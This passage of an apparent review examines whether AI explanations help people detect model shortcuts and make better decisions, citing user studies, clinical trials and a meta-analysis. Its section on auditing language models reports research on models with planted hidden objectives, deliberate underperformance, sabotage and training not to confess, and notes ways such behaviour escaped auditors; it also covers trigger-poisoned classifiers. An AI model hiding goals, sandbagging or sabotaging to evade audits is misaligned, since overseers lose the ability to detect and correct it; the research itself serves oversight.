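They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

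| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The conditions made the shortcut easier to detect. The researchers had planted it, snow is easy to see, and both of the model's mistakes were consistent with a reliance on snow. Twelve students suspected this before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

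In another experiment, the flaw was already in the data. The classifier that sorted online posts into "atheism" and "Christianity" got 94.0% right on the ordinary test, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where words like "Posting" did not help. Ribeiro and colleagues made a second version by removing many of the misleading words from the training data. It scored 88.6% on the ordinary test and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who relied on the ordinary test would have chosen the worse classifier. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers, and most picked the second as the better one.

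Other workers improved the worse classifier by marking words in its explanations that seemed irrelevant. The researchers then removed those words and retrained the classifier. Three rounds of this took less than 11 minutes of a worker's time in total. By contrast, participants in an earlier study by another group had looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing the problem.

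The workers only had to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Clinicians often have a harder task, because they must judge whether a highlighted patch of lung is relevant.

### Searching a whole dataset

A developer who checks a few explanations may miss a shortcut that affects only some cases. If a marker appears on 5% of a hospital's X-rays, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen heatmaps will come from an X-ray with the marker.

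Ribeiro and colleagues' remedy was to have software explain many cases and select a few that together cover the most important features. It looks for the set of cases V, up to a fixed size, with the highest value of

coverage(V) = Σ Iⱼ, over every feature j that appears in at least one explanation in V

where Iⱼ is the square root of feature j's total weight across all the explanations. A second case with the same features adds nothing to the sum, so the software prefers one with new features. Crowd workers picked the better religion classifier more often with these selections than with random ones.

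Lapuschkin and colleagues instead grouped the heatmaps for all the images in a class. They made the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Their program, SpRAy, finds groups of heatmaps that resemble each other but not the rest. Several distinct groups suggest that the model has several strategies. For the classifier that recognised some horses by a source tag, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other signs of riding, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

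The better evidence for this approach is a shortcut that nobody had suspected, in which a deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the blue strips at the edges of the pictures. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection without noticing it. They found it only after SpRAy separated the aeroplane heatmaps into clearly distinct groups. When they filled the edges differently, the network's output changed considerably.

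Someone still has to look at each group and recognise that a strategy is wrong. Grouping also probably works best for shortcuts that stay in one place, such as a border or a tag in the corner. A difference in contrast across the whole image might not produce a distinctive group.

### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. To test whether explanations would help her, they trained networks to judge bone development from X-rays of children's hands, arthritis from X-rays of knees, and dog breed from photographs. In each case they planted a signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

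They first confirmed that the networks used the signal. They took signal-free images that a network had placed in another class, added the signal, and scored the network by the fraction it then assigned to the class with the planted signal. They treated a network as relying on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then tested four kinds of saliency map, along with concept vectors and influence functions. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for images with the hospital tag:

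| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, clean model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when the model ignored it. For the dogs, the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart, so an engineer could easily have rejected a model that ignored the tag. The maps also missed the blur. For hand X-rays, maps of the models that relied on blur scored only 0.13 to 0.21.

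An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such images from models with and without the shortcut, and concluded that the maps would not alert her. The maps did differ, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for the hands in three of the four methods. But she would need a clean model to see the difference, and if she had one, she would probably use it instead of the model with the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common measure of how well different kinds of explanation do this.

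Concept vectors revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those specific signals, and rarely produced false positives. They were less reliable for the blur, even when the researchers tested for it, and the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, did not indicate a problem. Influence functions helped only if the researcher started with an image that contained the signal and noticed that the most influential training images also contained it. Software can also propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

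The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible misleading signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings for models that relied on a planted signal were:

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
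|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants less enthusiastic, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Participants who saw influential training images also gave clean models a 3, so they weren't distinguishing good models from bad ones. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the flawed models. When participants saw only predictions, the warning didn't change the median rating.

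### Clinicians and a biased model

A clinician has less opportunity than an engineer to discover a shortcut, because she sees one patient at a time and has a diagnosis to make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. The participants made diagnoses from written case descriptions based on real patients with respiratory failure. Six cases came with an AI prediction, and a random half of the participants also saw heatmaps that explained the predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

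Without AI, the participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| AI model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so even the upper limit would not have made up for the loss.

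The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps showed the models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to benefit from this, a clinician would have to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that thin bones are a sign of age, and conclude that the model was relying on the patient's age. She would then have to ignore the model's answer and diagnose the patient herself.

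### Poisoned classifiers

Sometimes an attacker plants the shortcut by "poisoning" a classifier so that it gives a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a patch of a certain colour. Ordinary tests miss this because the test images don't contain the trigger.

DARPA's explainable AI programme produced a tool for finding such classifiers. The tool generates adversarial examples, which can resemble the trigger. The user picks out a suspicious pattern, adds it to other images and checks whether the classifier's answers change. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA slide presentation, that a person with this tool performed better than the automated systems available in September 2020, but gives no figures. Unlike the clinicians, the users knew what kind of flaw to look for and could test a guess immediately. The comparison also did not include people without the tool, so it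 is unclear how much the tool contributed.

### Auditing language models

Researchers test methods for finding hidden flaws in language models with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model. The other three could study its internal activity, but they also had its training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability tools alone. In a game with models that deliberately underperformed, the UK's AI Security Institute found that tools for reading internal activity were useful but fragile, and missed some of the models.

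AuditBench made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and was trained not to admit to it. The auditor, an AI agent, ended each investigation with ten guesses at the behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with conversation alone. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the audited model's internal activity. It had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that had been trained more effectively not to confess.

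Much like the clinicians, the agents sometimes had the evidence and failed to use it. For example, one model wrote code that worked only for the tested cases. A sparse autoencoder identified features for competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never found the behaviour. In a more successful case, autoencoder features about AI governance led the agent to a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 with conversation alone. Two of the tools that generated varied prompts succeeded in 15 of 16.

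In a clinical version of the game, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models to use shortcuts that a medical model might plausibly learn, such as favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Three interpretability tools helped it find the racial bias, but one of them, which pushes the model's internal activity towards "honesty", made it worse at finding the age bias. Without these tools, the auditor did better when a model's chain of thought openly used the patient's race, sex or age, with a correlation of 0.79.

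Planting a flaw can damage a model in other ways, which makes all these results harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from an earlier study, they found that one tool for reading internal activity revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. An audit's result may therefore depend on how the researchers planted the flaw as well as on the tool.

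Auditors can also succeed without access to internal activity. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher had two hours to work out which of five models Anthropic had trained to sabotage its work. He used about 2,100 transcripts of automated tests and classified all five correctly, three as saboteurs and two as benign. The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over so many transcripts hid a few very incriminating ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so this was a fairly easy case.

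### Testing for the shortcut directly

Anyone who already suspects a shortcut can test for it without an explanation by removing the suspected feature, adding it to cases that lack it, or collecting new cases in which it no longer predicts the answer. Adebayo and colleagues added the blur and showed that models relied on it, even though the saliency maps did not reveal this. Wang and colleagues checked their planted biases using medical questions that differed only in whether the patient had the relevant trait. Direct tests also measure how much a shortcut matters. For example, the religion classifier's accuracy fell by 37 percentage points on the new web pages.

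| Method | Requires a suspicion? | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of single cases | Not strictly, but it helps greatly | A visible feature that the model may be using | Features that are hard to see; may also raise false alarms |
| Grouped heatmaps | No | Unexpected strategies across a dataset | Strategies that don't form a distinct group |
| Test on data from elsewhere | No | A drop in accuracy, and its size | The cause, and shortcuts that also work there |
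| Removing or adding a feature | Yes | Whether the model relies on it, and how much | Every feature that nobody thought to test |

Explanations and tests work best together. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to find the aeroplane shortcut, then changed the edges of the pictures to confirm it. Orgad and colleagues make a similar case for interpretability, arguing that standard tests detect failures but cannot explain their causes. If a new model does badly on a hospital's patients, the hospital could use heatmaps to look for possible causes, then test each one before asking the developer to retrain the model.

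Some shortcuts are hard to remove from an image for a test. A developer can cover a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but signs of a patient's age are in the bones, and Zech's team found that most parts of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital it came from. To test for shortcuts like these, the developer would need X-rays of patients with and without the disease who are similar in age or come from the same hospital.

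## How should explanations be tested with operators?

An explanation that helps a developer find a shortcut the model has learned may not help a clinician diagnose a patient, even if it is faithful to the model. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without it. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether people like the explanation, but such measures can be misleading about whether it improves their decisions.

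### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels, by whether they involve real users, other people or no one.

In "application-grounded" tests, people who do the job work on the real task. For a diagnostic program, doctors make diagnoses, and researchers measure whether the explanations reduce errors. A shorter version of the task, such as the written cases in the experiment with biased models, still counts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to check how helpful explanations from human experts would be. Only this level of testing directly checks whether the system serves its purpose, but the trials are slow and expensive, and the results may not apply to another task.

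"Human-grounded" tests use a simplified task, often with people who have no special expertise. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or name a change to the input that would change the output. Researchers can use these cheaper experiments to study general questions, such as which explanations people can understand in very little time. The experiments show whether people understand an explanation, but not whether a professional would make better decisions with it.

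"Functionally grounded" tests involve no people. A researcher scores the explanation with a formula, such as a count of its features, which assumes that shorter explanations are easier to read. The deletion and scrambling tests for faithfulness also work without people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level suitable for methods at an early stage, for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical, and for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. Counting features doesn't show whether clinicians do better with an explanation that has four features than with one that has nine.

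To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method and a trial result in each cell. Patterns in the table might show which cheap tests predict success on which tasks. They expected the table to be expensive because every cell needs a trial in a real application.

### What researchers measure

Researchers use five main kinds of measure in experiments with people.

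| Measure | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear or helpful an explanation seems | Whether it changes any decision |
| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the model | Whether the model deserves it |
| Prediction of the output | How often people foresee the model's answer | Whether they can tell that the answer is wrong |
| Decision accuracy | Share of final decisions that are right | Whether people accept more wrong advice than before |
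| Reliance | How often people follow the advice | Whether the advice was right |

These measures can disagree. For example, a clinician who has learned that a model reports pneumonia whenever the scanner's marker appears can predict its output perfectly, but that ability helps her only if she also knows that the marker has nothing to do with the disease.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) review how researchers measure trust and reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and stress that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour. A clinician with no time to check may follow a model she distrusts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an experiment in which people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed its recommendations. People who used the system's explanations more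 tended to rate their reliance higher, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to rate it lower.

### Preferences that did not predict performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested whether an easy substitute task gives the same result as the real one. Online workers looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage and explained its judgment by showing four similar meals or listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

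In the substitute task, participants predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, one kind for half of the photographs and the other kind for the rest.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
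| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made the decisions preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients more, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when shown similar meals, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the worse explanation. The prediction task happened to favour the better explanation, but its accuracy scores did not show the difference, since participants predicted 64% of the AI's decisions correctly with either kind. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

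People may pay more attention to an explanation when they are asked to predict the AI's decision than when they make the decision themselves with its help. They can't predict the AI's decision without studying the explanation, but they can make their own after only glancing at the recommendation.

The way researchers observe people may have a similar effect. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants think harder about them. But these participants were mostly graduate students, so the reversal could also be due to the change in who was tested.

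### Measuring appropriate reliance

Decision accuracy is close to what a hospital cares about, but it combines two effects that can work against each other. An explanation may persuade a clinician to correct her own mistakes and also to accept the model's. Researchers can separate the effects by recording her answer before she sees the model's advice and again afterwards. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas for two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. In words, they are:

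RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases in which she switches to the right advice / cases in which she was wrong and the model was right

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases in which she keeps her right answer / cases in which she was right and the model was wrong

Someone with perfectly appropriate reliance scores 100% on both RAIR and RSR, while someone who always follows the model has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%.

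In an invented example, a clinician reads 100 X-rays. She and the model are both right about 60 of them, only the model is right about 30, and only she is right about 10. Without explanations, she switches to the model's correct advice in 24 of the 30 cases and resists its wrong advice in 4 of the 10. With explanations, she switches in 27 and resists in 2.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
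|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 24/30 = 80% | 27/30 = 90% |
| RSR | 4/10 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Adopts the model's answer when they disagree | 30/40 = 75% | 35/40 = 88% |
| Right answers in total | 88 | 89 |

A study that measured only accuracy would report a small benefit, because the clinician gets one more case right with the explanations. But she now rejects half as many of the model's mistakes, because the explanations have made her follow the model more often whether it is right or wrong. She would get 90 cases right by copying the model every time.

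*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported a similar result. Explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but to a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The size of the drop in RSR is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0% to 24.6%. A combined score can also hide a lack of progress on wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

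Raees and Papangelis found 22 peer-reviewed studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Ten took the approach behind RAIR and RSR. Another ten looked only at the final answer, and counted anyone who answered correctly after correct advice as relying on it appropriately. In the X-ray example, this would credit the clinician with appropriate reliance in the 60 cases she got right before she saw the advice.

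RAIR and RSR also have gaps. They leave out cases where the person and the model make the same mistake, although a good explanation might have alerted the person to it. They also assume that each question has one right answer and that the person can only accept or reject the advice. A chatbot's treatment advice, however, may be right about the drug and wrong about the dose. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers have barely begun to develop measures for such answers.

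### Design choices that decide the result

Any trial of explanations needs an AI-only condition, a group that sees the model's advice without an explanation. In the experiment with meals, people without any AI got 46% of the answers right, slightly worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The AI-only group got 68% right and the group with explanations 74%. The advice alone accounts for 22 of the 28 percentage points between the first and last figures. Without the AI-only group, all 28 might have been attributed to the explanations. The remaining 6 points are a rough estimate because the AI-only group had only 19 people. Buçinca and colleagues reported accuracy on wrong advice only for the two kinds of explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations made people better or worse at resisting wrong advice.

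The model's error rate in the trial can determine whether explanations seem to help. In the X-ray example they raise RAIR by 10 percentage points and lower RSR by 20, so

change in right answers = 0.1 × A − 0.2 × B

where A is the number of cases in which only the model was right at first and B is the number in which only the clinician was. With 30 and 10 cases, she gains one right answer. With 20 of each, she loses two. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to measure RSR precisely, so a trial may contain more of it than operators meet at work. If the researchers report RAIR and RSR separately, a hospital can put its own numbers into the formula. The result will still be approximate, because people may behave differently once they notice how often a model is wrong.

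In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first and then saw the advice. RAIR and RSR require this, but many operators don't work that way. If the software displays "pneumonia, 87%" next to the X-ray, the clinician never forms an independent answer. Researchers can test that situation by showing the advice from the start and comparing people's accuracy with that of a group who judged the same cases without the model. They learn how often wrong advice lowers accuracy overall, but not which individuals it misled.

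Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, such as crowd workers, and in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. A person who can't judge fat content by eye has little basis for rejecting wrong advice, whatever the explanation shows. The same explanation might help a radiologist more, because she has more knowledge to check it against, or less, if she would have caught the mistake anyway. The review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it probably undercounts experiments with professionals.

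The time allowed in a test matters because explanations take time to read. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a bedside decision with the work of a scientist who can spend hours on a model's output. In the experiment with meals, the real task took 10 minutes on average, which leaves at most 25 seconds for each meal. A trial that gives clinicians unlimited time may not show how they would use an explanation on a busy ward. Most studies also measure only a single session, although reliance may change as people get to know a system.

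Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI instead of testing a real model, which lets researchers choose exactly when it is wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* generated one set of explanations by asking ChatGPT to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive. A language model can write a fluent case for either label. Experiments like these show how people react to plausible explanations, but a hospital would still need to check whether the explanations in its own product are faithful.

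### Testing whether people can act on an explanation

RAIR and RSR cover only the choice between accepting and rejecting advice, but operators do other things with an explanation. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer-science teachers about mock-ups of systems that recommend drug doses or course placements. From the interviews, they catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people might take with them. Of these actions, 13 take place in the software, such as asking for more information; 17 take place outside it, such as consulting a colleague; and 30 are mental, such as comparing the recommendation with what one already knows.

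A developer can use the catalogue to write down in advance what each piece of information should lead people to do, and then check whether they do it. Mansi and colleagues imagine a system that gives child-welfare workers a risk score for each family. The developer expects the workers to change which cases they investigate, but the workers may say they mainly need to consult other people and share their reasons. The developer could then add information about how co-workers decided similar cases and test the system again.

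The participants most often wanted links to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines, which feature attributions don't provide. They also didn't distinguish between the model, its explanation and the rest of the screen, so when an operator complains that "the system" doesn't fit her work, a developer has to ask which part she means.

The interviews recorded what people said they would do with a mock-up that did not respond to clicks, and they may act differently at work. About 2,190 of the roughly 2,660 actions they mentioned were mental. One doctor struggled to name an action and settled on "I think I would trust the application more." A doctor who trusts the application more, or acts on its explanation, may still choose the wrong dose. The catalogue can help a developer decide what to test, but someone still has to measure whether the explanations lead to better decisions.

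### AI models as participants

Because trials with people are slow and expensive, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried using AI models as participants. They adapted five published experiments for 14 models that can process text and images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. In four experiments, they checked whether the models' results ranked the explanations in the same order as people's results. In the fifth, they checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that demanded bigger changes.

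The models' scores don't have to match people's for the order to be right, just as two badly adjusted thermometers can agree on which room is warmer. The order of two explanations, A and B, is certain to survive if

|model's error for A − model's error for B| < |people's score for A − people's score for B|

Suppose people get 70% of answers right with A and 66% with B, and a model gets 90% and 87%. The model's scores are too high by 20 and 21 percentage points. These errors differ by only 1 point, less than the 4-point gap between people's scores, so A still comes out ahead. If the model got 92% with B, the errors would differ by 6 points and B would wrongly seem better.

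Across all models and experiments, the average rank correlation between models and people was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because three of the five experiments compared only three conditions, and a random order of three items correlates positively with the correct order half the time. In the experiment on reliance, all 14 models had a positive correlation, but only four reproduced people's order exactly. In an experiment where healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a model, two of the Claude models had a correlation of −0.5.

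The reliance experiment also lacked an AI-only condition, in which the models would get advice without an explanation. They got either no advice or advice with an explanation. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models accept wrong advice as often as people do. On a companion task with short biographies, the models did so well without advice that explanations could improve little. For the same reason, a simulated clinician who already knows the diagnosis would be a poor test of an explanation.

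Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that running one model many times does not reproduce how people differ in expertise and attention. They expect simulations to complement user testing, not replace it. A developer with twenty candidate explanations might use simulations to choose a few, then test those with operators.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support the people who use them, but it doesn't define how to tell whether they do. Under *Article 13*, in the European Commission's current text, a system must be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. Under *Article 14*, the system must be provided to the deployer in a form that enables the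 people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article sets a test, such as a minimum RSR or a trial with operators. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards could still specify a test, but by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

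## Do explanations improve operators' decisions?

People who get an AI system's advice with an explanation make slightly better decisions, on average, than people who get the advice alone, though results vary between trials. Explanations seem to have helped radiologists in one experiment, but in others they led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). They did better than people given AI advice without explanations by just 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

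The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread around their average. Haag used it as the unit because the experiments set very different tasks:

effect = (average score with explanations − average score without them) / standard deviation

Suppose clinicians' accuracy on a set of X-rays has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An effect of 0.52 would then be about 5 points, and an effect of 0.09 would be about 0.9 points, or one more correct answer for every 110 X-rays. With an effect of 0.09, the average person with explanations would outscore about 54% of the people who saw only the advice, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

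The true effect may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, for example from the way researchers assigned people to groups or dropped participants from the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in the experiments at high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure could easily be due to chance.

Chance accounted for about half of the variation between results in the AI-only comparison. Without five unusual results, the share not explained by chance fell to 15%, and the average effect stayed almost the same, at 0.10. The kind of explanation does not seem to account for the differences. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the gaps were not statistically significant.

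Haag included only classification tasks, in which each decision is right or wrong. The results may not apply to estimates, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, or to explanations that people study afterwards to learn. Haag also left out experiments in which the same people tried several versions of a system, and did not measure how long decisions took.

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong.

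### Written explanations of skin disease

Two recent medical trials seem to conflict. In one, written explanations made members of the public more vulnerable to the AI's errors and did not clearly help physicians. In the other, written explanations made radiologists more accurate.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues first tested 623 people without medical training. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy with each kind of advice, in percentage points, compared with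 the same people's judgments without AI.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the gains and the losses, and written explanations did so most. They look best in the last column because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, these figures imply that adding a written explanation to the bare prediction changes accuracy by

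4.8 × p − 6.5 × (1 − p)

percentage points. With ten right answers out of 12, this gives the trial's overall difference of 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. The change turns negative when p falls below about 58%. By that point, however, every kind of advice in the table would do more harm than good. (The calculation assumes that people would treat a less accurate AI in the same way.)

A small rise in average accuracy may not be worthwhile if it comes with more serious mistakes. Most of the participants' improvement with AI came from harmless moles, but missing a melanoma is usually much worse than sending a patient with a harmless mole for a check-up. Participants would also have done better by always copying the AI, which would have given them 83% accuracy. Those with written explanations reached about 77%.

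GPT-4V wrote a justification for whatever a separate model had predicted, so its text could be plausible without reflecting how that model reached its prediction. When the model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognised warning sign. Dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and participants trusted the written ones more than heatmaps or similar images even when the quality was low.

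Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task, which was to name the three most likely diseases in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the bare prediction raised that accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7 points. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that the explanations hurt. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

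Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors. In Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion.

That may be true, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so the AI's mistakes couldn't have lowered their accuracy by 20 points. They also ignored a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, yet with its help they were right in only about 33%. The public and the physicians did different tasks, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task.

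### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans, and typed the answers in their own words. One group worked without AI, and the rest received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

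| Output | Radiologists | AI's accuracy | Average length | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 63 words | +5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 209 words | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 189 words | +12.2 points |

Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation did 7.2 points better than those given the short answer. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero or very large. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 12 points. The effect is therefore roughly 0.6 standard deviations, several times Haag's average effect of 0.09.

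Part of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct advice about 90% of the time, so the extra correct case could have added 4.5 percentage points (0.9/20) to their accuracy if none of them would otherwise have solved it. The real contribution must be smaller, since some would have solved it anyway. A hospital could get this benefit even if nobody read the steps.

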